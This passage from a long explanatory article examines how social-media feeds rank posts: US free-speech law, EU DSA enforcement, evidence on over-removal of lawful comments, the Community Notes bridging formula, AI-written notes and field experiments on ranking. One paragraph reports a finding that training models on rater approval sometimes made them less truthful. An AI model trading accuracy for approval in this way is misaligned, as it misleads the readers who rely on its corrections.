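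*First Amendment Governance*, a law review article, argues that this is troubling. Kagan also called "a well-functioning sphere of expression" critically important, yet under the Court's approach the government can't act to make expression more diverse. The law protects listeners from the state but not from powerful companies. The article proposes more modest remedies, including disclosure rules and a narrow ban on false election speech. R Street is wary even of compulsory audits, because officials might use the findings to justify regulation that limits what platforms are willing to host.

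Kazaryan notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether the protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no human standards for content. A pure engagement ranker might therefore have weaker protection than one designed to promote accuracy. Kazaryan thinks this exception is mostly theoretical, because people set the policies behind today's feeds.

Treating ranking as speech can also make a platform liable for it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. Section 230 therefore didn't block a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a choking challenge that the app recommended to her. If other courts follow this reasoning, platforms may face liability for recommending a post but not for hosting it. They could respond by limiting recommendations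 of risky posts, such as the accusation against the council's chair.

California's legislature tried to create a similar liability by statute. SB 771 would have let people sue when an algorithm delivered content that violated civil rights laws, and would have presumed that the platform knew what its algorithm was doing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to R Street, free-speech advocates had said it would force platforms to take down large amounts of lawful speech.

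### What regulators have pursued

The European Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These are some of its main cases up to early December 2026. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still contest.

| Company | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers |
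| Temu | €200 million fine, 2026 | Failure to assess the risk of illegal products properly |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, 2026 | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram |
| TikTok and Meta | Preliminary findings, 2026 | Features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations |
| TikTok | Findings, November 2026 | Recommendations that may expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content |
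| Meta | Binding commitments, November 2026 | Complicated procedures for reporting posts and making appeals |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Scam advertisements |

None of these cases concerned whether ordinary posts were true or whether people answered one another's arguments. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate identifies children's safety, platform design and the quality of risk assessments as the main themes. The November case against TikTok directly concerns ranking, but it focuses on harm to vulnerable users. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026).

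The scam case comes closest to being about truth. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes advertisements with AI-generated images of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. These are lies, but the Commission is pursuing the case because they expose users to financial loss. Scanlon's defence of laws against false advertising also applies here.

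Two other cases concern public debate more directly. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to stop people manipulating its recommendations. The investigation is about coordinated deception, not the accuracy of what candidates said. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, a Dutch court ordered Meta to save users' choice of a feed without profiling, because its apps kept switching them back. The ruling protected users' control over their feeds, regardless of the quality of the posts.

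British enforcement has also focused on other matters. In late 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its information requests, and a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks.

Regulators have good reason to avoid judging the quality of debate. An official who fined a platform for promoting bad arguments about the school would have to decide which arguments were bad. Mill's objection to deciding such questions for other people applies more strongly to a government than to a company, because a government can impose its judgement on every platform at once. But because regulators hold back, a platform can satisfy them without learning anything about how its ranking affects debate.

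### Does fear of the law remove lawful speech?

Germany tested the liability argument before the DSA. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large platforms to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours and allowed fines of up to €50 million, as the journalist Leuzinger explains. The original law had no matching fine for removing lawful posts, so critics expected platforms to delete almost anything that users reported.

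At first, platforms evidently didn't remove every post that had a small chance of being illegal. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items that people reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%, according to the companies' transparency reports. One reason may be that the law punished systematic failures, so a single mistake was unlikely to lead to a €50 million fine. But these figures don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and they leave out posts that platforms removed before anyone reported them.

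*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tracked deleted comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media organisations and politicians in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in June and July 2023, software checked for new comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which later disappeared. Legal experts from each country then judged up to 1,000 deleted comments from each of the six groups.

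| Country and platform | Share of comments that disappeared | Share of deleted comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The great majority of deleted comments in every group were therefore lawful. Between 56% and 83% of deleted comments, depending on the group, were general expressions of opinion with no insult or hate speech. One said that a woman in Sweden had given birth without proper pain relief, the kind of testimony people need when they debate hospitals.

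It is much less clear that the law caused these deletions. The commenter, the people running the page or the platform could have deleted a comment, and the researchers couldn't tell which. People often delete their own comments to fix a typo or because they regret them. Some of the deleted comments were spam, which is usually lawful but which platforms have good reason to remove. Spam made up 29.5% of deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages.

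Even when the platform itself deleted a lawful comment, the comment may have broken the platform's rules. Meta reports that nine in ten of its removals are correct by its own standards, which can be true even if nearly all of those posts are legal.

The comparison between countries is also inconclusive. If NetzDG had caused a wave of deletions, comments should have disappeared more often in Germany than in countries where it didn't apply. They did on YouTube, but on Facebook they disappeared about half as often in Germany as in France. Other differences between the countries could explain either result. Riots broke out in France during the study after police killed a teenager. Several large Swedish news organisations had closed their YouTube comments, so smaller and more partisan channels took their place in the sample.

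The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much lawful content may be a bigger problem than removing too little illegal content. Its data can't support that comparison, because the legal experts judged only the comments that had disappeared. On the German Facebook pages, about 2,060 lawful comments disappeared and about 351,000 comments stayed up. If just 1% of those that stayed up were illegal, about 3,500 illegal comments would still be online. The study is good evidence that lawful comments often disappear, but weak evidence that legal pressure removes them. It also predates late August 2023, when the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms.

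### Making wrongful removal expensive

Legislators can change the balance by giving platforms stronger reasons to leave lawful posts up. The DSA gives users at least six months to file a free appeal against a removal or demotion, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Users can also take their case to an independent dispute body. Platforms have to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their own terms, and very large ones must assess threats to it as a systemic risk. In principle, the Commission could fine them for removing too much.

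Appeals can protect even people who never appeal, because reviewing them makes it more expensive for the platform to remove lawful posts. Suppose one in ten people whose lawful posts are removed appeals, and each appeal costs the platform 20 to review. The average cost of removing a lawful post rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, so the chance of illegality at which the platform removes a post rises from about 1% to 2.9%. The platform would then leave up all 1,000 of the posts with a 2% chance of being illegal. If it removed them anyway and restored lawful posts only on appeal, 882 of the 980 lawful posts would stay down.

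This effect depends on the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Under Meta's commitments to the Commission, the tool for reporting illegal posts will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users who appeal against a removal or demotion will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. Easier reporting will probably lead to more removals, and easier appeals to more reversals, so the net effect on lawful speech is hard to predict. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the changes superficial and says that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

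The speed of an appeal also matters. If the platform restores the accusation against the council's chair a week after the vote on the school, the author has won the appeal, but the voters did not see the post before voting.

The DSA's rules on access to data may help public debate more than its rules on appeals do. Researchers who meet conditions on independence, data security and publication can request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse. Platforms can ask to change a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but they must propose another way to provide access. With records of who saw what, researchers could apply the correlation, selection and coverage tests without an official ruling on who was right about the school.

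### Do risk assessments measure civic discourse?

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments, their measures to reduce the risks, and the results of a yearly independent audit. But it doesn't define civic discourse or specify how to measure it. Platforms must assess "negative effects" on civic discourse, but the DSA doesn't specify what to compare the platform with, so a feed ranked for engagement might look harmful compared with a chronological feed but harmless compared with last year's version.

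Outside groups have tried to fill this gap. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, from the European civil liberties organisation Liberties, proposes starting with the features of discourse that help a democracy work, then looking for threats to them. *Systemic Risk in Digital Services*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes benchmarks for judging how platforms handle risks to elections.

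In their first published assessments, from late 2024, the platforms mostly rated how likely and serious each risk was, listed their policies, and rated the risk that remained. These assessments record a procedure and each company's opinion of its own work, but they don't show whether users came to hold more accurate beliefs or encountered opposing views. An auditor can confirm that a company carried out the required steps without learning whether either happened.

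The European Commission has begun to reject assessments that lack evidence. According to Sarah K, it called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta hadn't adequately considered outside research. It faulted Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service. A platform can also describe a problem every year without reducing it. In the scam case, the Commission said that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports.

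These cases are encouraging, but they involve illegal products, which regulators can count, and underage users, whose number they can estimate. For civic discourse, platforms would first have to agree to measure something, such as the accuracy of the posts they show or the share of people who see a correction after a false claim. The DSA already lists testing and changing recommenders among the ways to reduce risk, and it lets the Commission ask how a platform tests its recommender. If fines depended on the results, independent researchers would have to choose which posts to check, because a platform could otherwise pick topics on which its feed did well.

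## Ranking directly for accuracy and agreement across divides

A platform can rank by measures that are closer to truth and good argument than engagement, safety or compliance are, but these measures are still proxies. It could favour sources with a good reputation, or content that opposing camps both rate well, an approach called bridging. It could also have a language model score each post against a written description of a value such as tolerance. Bridging is the easiest of these to study, because X uses it to choose which corrections appear under misleading posts, and publishes the code and data. These corrections seem mostly accurate, but few appear on the most divisive subjects.

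### Favouring credible sources

To favour credible sources, the ranker looks up the site that a post links to and adds a term for its credibility:

score = engagement score + weight × credibility of the site

The credibility ratings can come from a company such as NewsGuard, but platforms also infer credibility from other data. Cunningham and colleagues list the signals Facebook has used, including scores from professional raters, fact-checkers' labels, a site's place in the network of links between websites, and the traffic the site gets from outside Facebook.

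Suppose three posts about the school closure compete for the top of a feed, and credibility has a weight of 0.2.

| Post | Engagement score | Credibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article from a dubious site | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Parent's post about the bus ride | 0.35 | No link to rate | 0.35 or 0.47 |
| Article from a careful newspaper | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The newspaper moves from last place to first. The parent's post falls to last if the software counts a missing rating as zero, but stays second if the software assigns it an average rating of 0.6. So how the platform treats posts without links can matter as much as the ratings.

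A mild preference for credible publishers may reduce engagement only slightly. Moehring's estimates for Reddit suggested that it would lose only 2% of comments. A score based on a page's origins can also penalise people who copy whatever is popular, whereas an engagement score rewards them. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Americans with a shared identity, such as African Americans or Christians. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

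A reputation takes longer to build than a viral post, so it is harder to fake. But ranking by reputation favors established outlets. If a resident obtains the school's accounts and a newspaper later copies the story, the newspaper will rank higher than the resident. That is hard to reconcile with Lazar's principle that speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience.

### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

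Facebook has also used a "broad trust" score, which rises with the diversity of the people who engage with a source. This is a simple form of bridging, an idea that Ovadya and Thorburn set out in general form in 2023. An ordinary recommender uses data on which users agree with one another to show people more of what their own camp likes, while a bridging system uses the same data to find what appeals across camps. In a 2020 internal Facebook study, comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side, with more helpful and respectful language.

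The largest test of bridging is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the programme's original name, describe the formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

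The global mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater intercept measures how lenient a given rater is. The factors are positions on a line, which the software infers from who agrees with whom. It does this without being given labels for who is on the left or the right, but the line roughly matches that division. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, so the model predicts a higher rating.

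The note intercept measures the approval that raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain. In the 2022 design, X showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and rejected it if the intercept was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. X has since supplemented this formula with further models and checks.

Suppose 90% of a town's raters want to keep the school (factor +1) and 10% want to close it (factor −1). The global mean is 0.5, and everyone is equally lenient. Two notes are candidates to appear under the false claim that heating costs have doubled.

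| Note | Approval among "keep" raters | Approval among "close" raters | Overall approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council invented this to get rid of the school" | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| "The town's accounts show a rise of 8%" | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |

For the note accusing the council, 0.5 + intercept + factor must equal 1 in one camp, and 0.5 + intercept − factor must equal 0 in the other. The only solution is an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5, so viewpoint explains all of the note's popularity. For the note about the accounts, both sums must equal 0.9, which gives an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0, so X would show only this note.

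X's earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, would have passed both notes. X replaced this rule in early March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). In a survey experiment by Wojcik's team, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule.

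In this simplified version, a note's intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, whatever the size of each camp. To reach the 0.40 needed to appear, the two rates must add up to at least 180%. If approval in either camp is below 80%, the note can't appear, even if everyone in the other camp approves of it.

The real software also penalises large values (regularisation), and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten "keep" raters all approve of a note that nobody else has rated. Either a high intercept or a high factor would explain their ratings equally well. Because the penalty on intercepts is heavier, the software attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint, and the intercept is only 0.08.

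### How well the notes work

The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. Writers can find plenty of good sources on vaccines, so the result may not hold for a dispute over what a politician meant.

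Most notes never appear. *Two Fault Lines*, which covers 2.33 million notes in X's data from June 2026, reports that 10.85% were shown. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Some of the notes that weren't shown were no doubt wrong or unnecessary, but Truong and colleagues found in a 2025 simulation that the algorithm also suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

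Even a good note takes time to appear, because it has to collect enough ratings from both sides. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of what notes do once they are up. In one, reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

Delay can greatly reduce this effect. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, a 46% cut in later reposts reduces the total by only 9%.

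### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, while people continued to rate them. A year later, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues. The Community Writer, a program built by X's own team, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 but used only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

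In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, though by the smallest margin on the right. Raters' tags suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). When a note has few ratings, regularisation keeps its score (the intercept) close to zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones (0.21, compared with 0.18).

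*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later comparison across the whole platform, X showed 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The paper also studies notes that X's model Grok drafts and then revises after people suggest changes. Revision made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached the public. Half of the Grok notes had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated one draft didn't rate the next.

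None of these figures measures whether AI notes are true. The Community Writer picks posts and drafts partly by predicting whether raters will approve. X also lets AI writers submit more notes as their hit rate rises, up to 50 a day at 10% and 500 at 20%. El and Zou found that training on approval sometimes made models less truthful. That danger is probably smaller here, because raters can open a note's sources and opposing raters must agree on it. But rewarding approval also discourages notes on topics where opponents seldom agree.

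Human writers still have advantages that approval rates don't measure. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) points to breaking news, specialist subjects, and cases where a writer has to understand how readers will interpret a post. Human writers can also notice topics that the AI writers overlook.

### Meta's version

In the United States, Meta replaced its fact-checkers with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The figures above on accuracy and spread all come from X, so they don't show how well Meta's notes work. Meta's rules, its volunteers and the posts they see may all differ from those on X.

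Replacing fact-checkers with notes could also weaken the notes. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, Zhao and Naaman found that community notes are faster than professional fact-checks but tend to build on those fact-checks when a false claim is common. If fact-checkers lose Meta's funding and publish less, volunteers on every platform will have less to cite.

### Scoring posts against a written value

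Language models make it possible to rank posts by almost any quality that someone can describe. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, developed a method for doing so:

1. Choose a concept that social scientists already measure. They chose anti-democratic attitudes, which cover eight things, including support for partisan violence, distrust of other people and opposition to cooperation between parties.
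2. Turn the survey questions into instructions, and have people code a set of posts to check that the instructions are clear.
3. Give the instructions to a language model, here GPT-4, which rates how far each post promotes each attitude. Add the eight ratings together.
4. Move posts with high totals down the feed.

GPT-4's scores correlated with those of human coders at 0.75, and participants who saw the re-ranked feed became somewhat less hostile to the other party. Reduced hostility is a social benefit, but it is different from accuracy. A true report that one party's leader took bribes might well promote hostility to that party, and the ranker would then rank it lower.

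Jia's team chose the value for everyone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* instead lets each user give a weight between −1 and 1 to each of 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and tolerance. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The post's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

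Take a user who sets caring to 1, responsibility to 0.5 and everything else to 0. The ratings are invented.

| Post | Caring | Responsibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent explains the longer bus ride | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "Heating costs have doubled and our children will freeze" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Treasurer publishes the accounts | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Accuracy is not one of the 19 values, so the false claim ranks above the document that refutes it. The method also favours posts that express values over posts that report facts. In the feeds that participants built, all four broad groups of values became more prominent on average. A post that attacks a value scores 0, the same as a post that ignores it, so a user who wants less intolerance can't ask for that directly.

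Users may also find it hard to tell whether the ranker is doing what they asked. When the researchers ranked a feed by a single value that mattered to the participant, participants could tell it apart from X's normal feed 76% of the time. When participants set the weights themselves and changed more than one, they told the two feeds apart only 61.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

A platform could instead instruct the ranking model to favour accuracy or reason-giving. The ranking would then be only as good as the model's assessment of those qualities, and different models' ratings agree much less on the quality of reasons than on politeness.

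### Applying the four tests

Agreement between opponents is good evidence of truth when they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but like any pooled rating, it can't correct an error that both sides share. Suppose 5% of raters in each camp are engineers who know that a note about the school's boiler is wrong, and everyone else approves of it. The note's intercept is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so X shows it. The engineers are right, but the model treats their objections as noise because they don't form a separate camp.

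Under bridging, a correct minority that forms a camp can block a false note, which is an improvement on majority voting. But it can't get a true note shown if the majority rejects it, so bridging doesn't give minority opinions the encouragement Mill thought they deserved.

The software can also miss important disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* found that raters also differ along a second line, largely independent of left and right, which it interprets as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X showed 71.5% of those with the least disagreement along this second line and 11.7% of those with the most. A note that cites official statistics may therefore not be shown because some raters on both the left and the right distrust officials. The paper leaves open whether X should show such notes. Requiring agreement along both lines would block even more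 of them, while accepting agreement along either would let more through, including bad ones.

Wojcik and colleagues set a high bar for notes because they thought a bad note would do more harm than a missing one. That works for notes, which compete only for the space under a particular post. But if a whole feed were ranked by bridging, posts on every subject would compete with each other, and warnings about scams would tend to rank above arguments about immigration. A platform could limit this by comparing posts only with others on the same topic.

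Ranking by source carries a milder risk at the top, where the best-rated site's most engaging article may also be its most misleading.

People who write notes can win raters' approval by citing evidence, which improves the notes, whereas authors who adapt to an engagement ranker may just add outrage. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) found that the odds of a rater judging a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if it linked to an outside source.

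Raters can still cheat. In the earlier example, ten approving ratings from one camp gave an intercept of 0.08. A single approving rating from the other camp would raise it to 0.48, above the threshold. X's extra checks make the real system harder to manipulate, but ratings from the scarcer side remain valuable. A group could run accounts that vote like its opponents for months and then use them to approve its own notes. In Truong's simulation, small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

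One of X's defences disadvantages honest dissenters. In the 2022 design, the software ignored raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This and a similar check on note writers removed about half of all raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that such systems push minority raters towards the majority view. They propose instead to weight people by how reliable their ratings have proved.

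Influence is also uneven because a small share of raters cast most of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's scoring without some of the most active and polarised raters and found that these raters affect how stable the verdicts are.

Nobody has tested value-based ranking with authors who know about it. Both studies re-ranked posts whose authors had no reason to write for the new score. Authors who knew about the score could easily add a line about caring for children to try to raise it.

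A note puts the answer directly under the claim, which ranking posts one at a time can't do. If the false heating claim gets 10,000 viewers and a note appears after the first 6,000, the other 4,000 can see both. That is twice as many as saw the treasurer's accounts in the earlier example. To reach half the viewers, the note would have to appear before more than 5,000 people had seen the claim.

However, someone has to write the note and enough people have to rate it. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in *Two Fault Lines* were in Greek, and they got about half as many ratings as the typical note. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the rate at which X showed Greek notes was about the same as for other notes, so the problem is too few people more than too little agreement. Elections are a harder case. In a study of 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Community Notes systematically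 leaves too much polarising content around elections without a note.

### Who should choose the objective?

In all of these designs, someone must decide what the ranker should favour, whether by picking the credible sites, the divide across which people must agree, or the value written into the instructions. The platform, the state, a citizens' panel and the users each have a claim to make that choice.

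A platform has the data and the engineers, and in the United States it has a strong legal right to choose how to rank posts. But its interest in advertising revenue pulls it back towards engagement, and users can't vote its managers out. A government can claim a democratic mandate, but the party in power has an interest in what people read about it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* warns that platforms or governments could use its method to force values on a population. Jia and colleagues found that participants didn't see their re-ranked feeds as a threat to free speech. This suggests that people may accept re-ranking, but they may not notice a slant they share.

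A panel of randomly chosen citizens would be harder to accuse of self-interest. If 60% of the public held some view about ranking, a random panel of 100 would start with a majority for it about 97% of the time. Members could hear evidence and question engineers, which few users have time to do. But whoever writes the panel's questions would have a lot of influence. A panel could also settle broad priorities more easily than it could set the weights for sixty predictions. Cheng and colleagues suggest a daily ballot in which all users vote on temporary priorities, such as more local news. That would include more people, but organised groups could easily dominate a vote that most users ignored.

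The case for letting users choose is that they have a right to decide what deserves their attention, and that one answer shouldn't be imposed on people who want different things. Some users want to avoid unreliable posts altogether, for example, while others want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it. Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds that other people built, so they don't have to adjust any weights themselves. Cheng and colleagues also propose rankers that anyone can copy and modify, and feeds that users could direct in plain language.

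Few people use the controls they already have over their feeds. At most platforms in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, only a few per cent of users used any control beyond following accounts. On Twitter in 2022, between 1 and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Workshop participants doubted that people who don't use simple controls would write full sentences to an AI assistant.

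Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are happy with what they get. Young users told Meta that changing their notification settings felt overwhelming, and one platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. Defaults also have a large effect. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72% turned the feature on, but 35% kept it when it was on by default.

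The default therefore decides what most people see, and a platform that offers a menu of feeds must still choose which one is the default. If 5% of the town's residents pick a feed that favours accuracy and opposing arguments, the other 95% will still vote on the school after reading what the default feed showed them.

This makes it reasonable to treat the default ranking differently from the alternatives. Users can have wide freedom over their own feeds, because a bad choice mainly affects the person who made it. The default shapes what a whole town knows, so the public has a stronger claim to help set it, perhaps through a panel that chooses priorities. The state's safest role is to require platforms to publish their ranking objectives and let independent researchers test them, since officials can enforce these rules without deciding which posts are true.

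## What field experiments show about changing the ranking

Changing a feed's ranking changes what people see quickly, but in field experiments it has had small political effects or none and hasn't made users measurably better informed. Because these experiments randomly assign individual users to different feeds, they can show how a ranking affects readers, but not how authors would respond if a whole platform adopted it.

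### Turning the ranking off

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The political scientist Andrew Guess and 16 other academics ran it with researchers from Meta, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. They gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the normal ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

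People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. On Facebook, they also saw a larger share of untrustworthy content, which the team defined as posts from accounts with at least two reports against them. The ranked feed's share was 40.9% lower, but that feed contained more uncivil language. Facebook's ranking therefore did better than chronological order on a rough measure of truth but worse on a rough measure of respect.

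After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes that Guess's team measured.

However, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment. These "break-glass" changes aimed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, so the normal feed used for comparison wasn't the one people usually got. In a separate Facebook dataset, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November to 8 March than in the rest of the year around the experiment.

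The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, which makes it 59 in the ranked feed. The estimate assumes that the emergency changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that people saw the same number of posts each day.

| Assumed effect of the emergency changes | Ranked feed without them | Increase from switching to a chronological feed |
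|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 69% |
| A 24% cut from 3 November onwards | 68 | 46% |
| A 24% cut throughout the experiment | 78 | 29% |

Facebook's ranking still does better than the chronological feed in every row, but by much less than the published figure in the last row. Even this is uncertain, because Bagchi's team used ratings of news sites and counted only links that people had shared at least 100 times, while Guess's team counted reports against accounts. The amount of false news in circulation may also have changed after the election.

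Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report the emergency changes. The argument has since widened to include Meta's role in such research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which criticises industry control of these collaborations, says none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes.

The emergency measures also make the results on attitudes harder to interpret. They probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and people's attitudes still didn't change. But if the measures also made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment may have understated how much Facebook's everyday ranking polarizes people.

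Changing its ranking apparently let Facebook cut the share of untrustworthy news by about a quarter, which may be the most useful lesson for anyone choosing a ranking objective. Facebook later dropped the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said it did so for the sake of growth.

### Turning it on

Most people in the Meta experiment had used ranked feeds for years before researchers took the ranking away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of turning ranking on. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants were already using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the team, working without X's involvement, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people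 who finished spent an average of seven weeks in the experiment.

This table covers the people who started on the chronological feed. The figures on views come from about 1,200 of them, and the figures on followed accounts come from 556.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
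| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Didn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Gauthier's team combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If views follow a bell curve, a shift that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on the 3,759 people who had started with it. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarization or party loyalty.

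The accounts people follow may explain why the effect went only one way. The team used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one. The ranked feed also contained more conservative posts. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they switched back.

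A few new accounts can change a chronological feed a lot. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day. Through the ranked feed, they find and follow five activists who each post 20 times a day. If they return to the chronological feed, it will contain 300 posts a day instead of 200, and a third of them will come from the five activists. In Gauthier's data, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts available in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't.

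This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

The shift may not be toward conservative positions in other settings either. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. On his account, the ranking amplified the political posts that drew the most reactions, and those posts happened to be conservative in that setting.

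The survey can't show whether someone who decided that immigration matters more had read a good argument or a false one, so a change of opinion isn't evidence of error. The fall in posts from news organisations is a reason to worry about accuracy, but the team didn't check whether the posts that replaced them were true.

### Demoting hostility and promoting better posts

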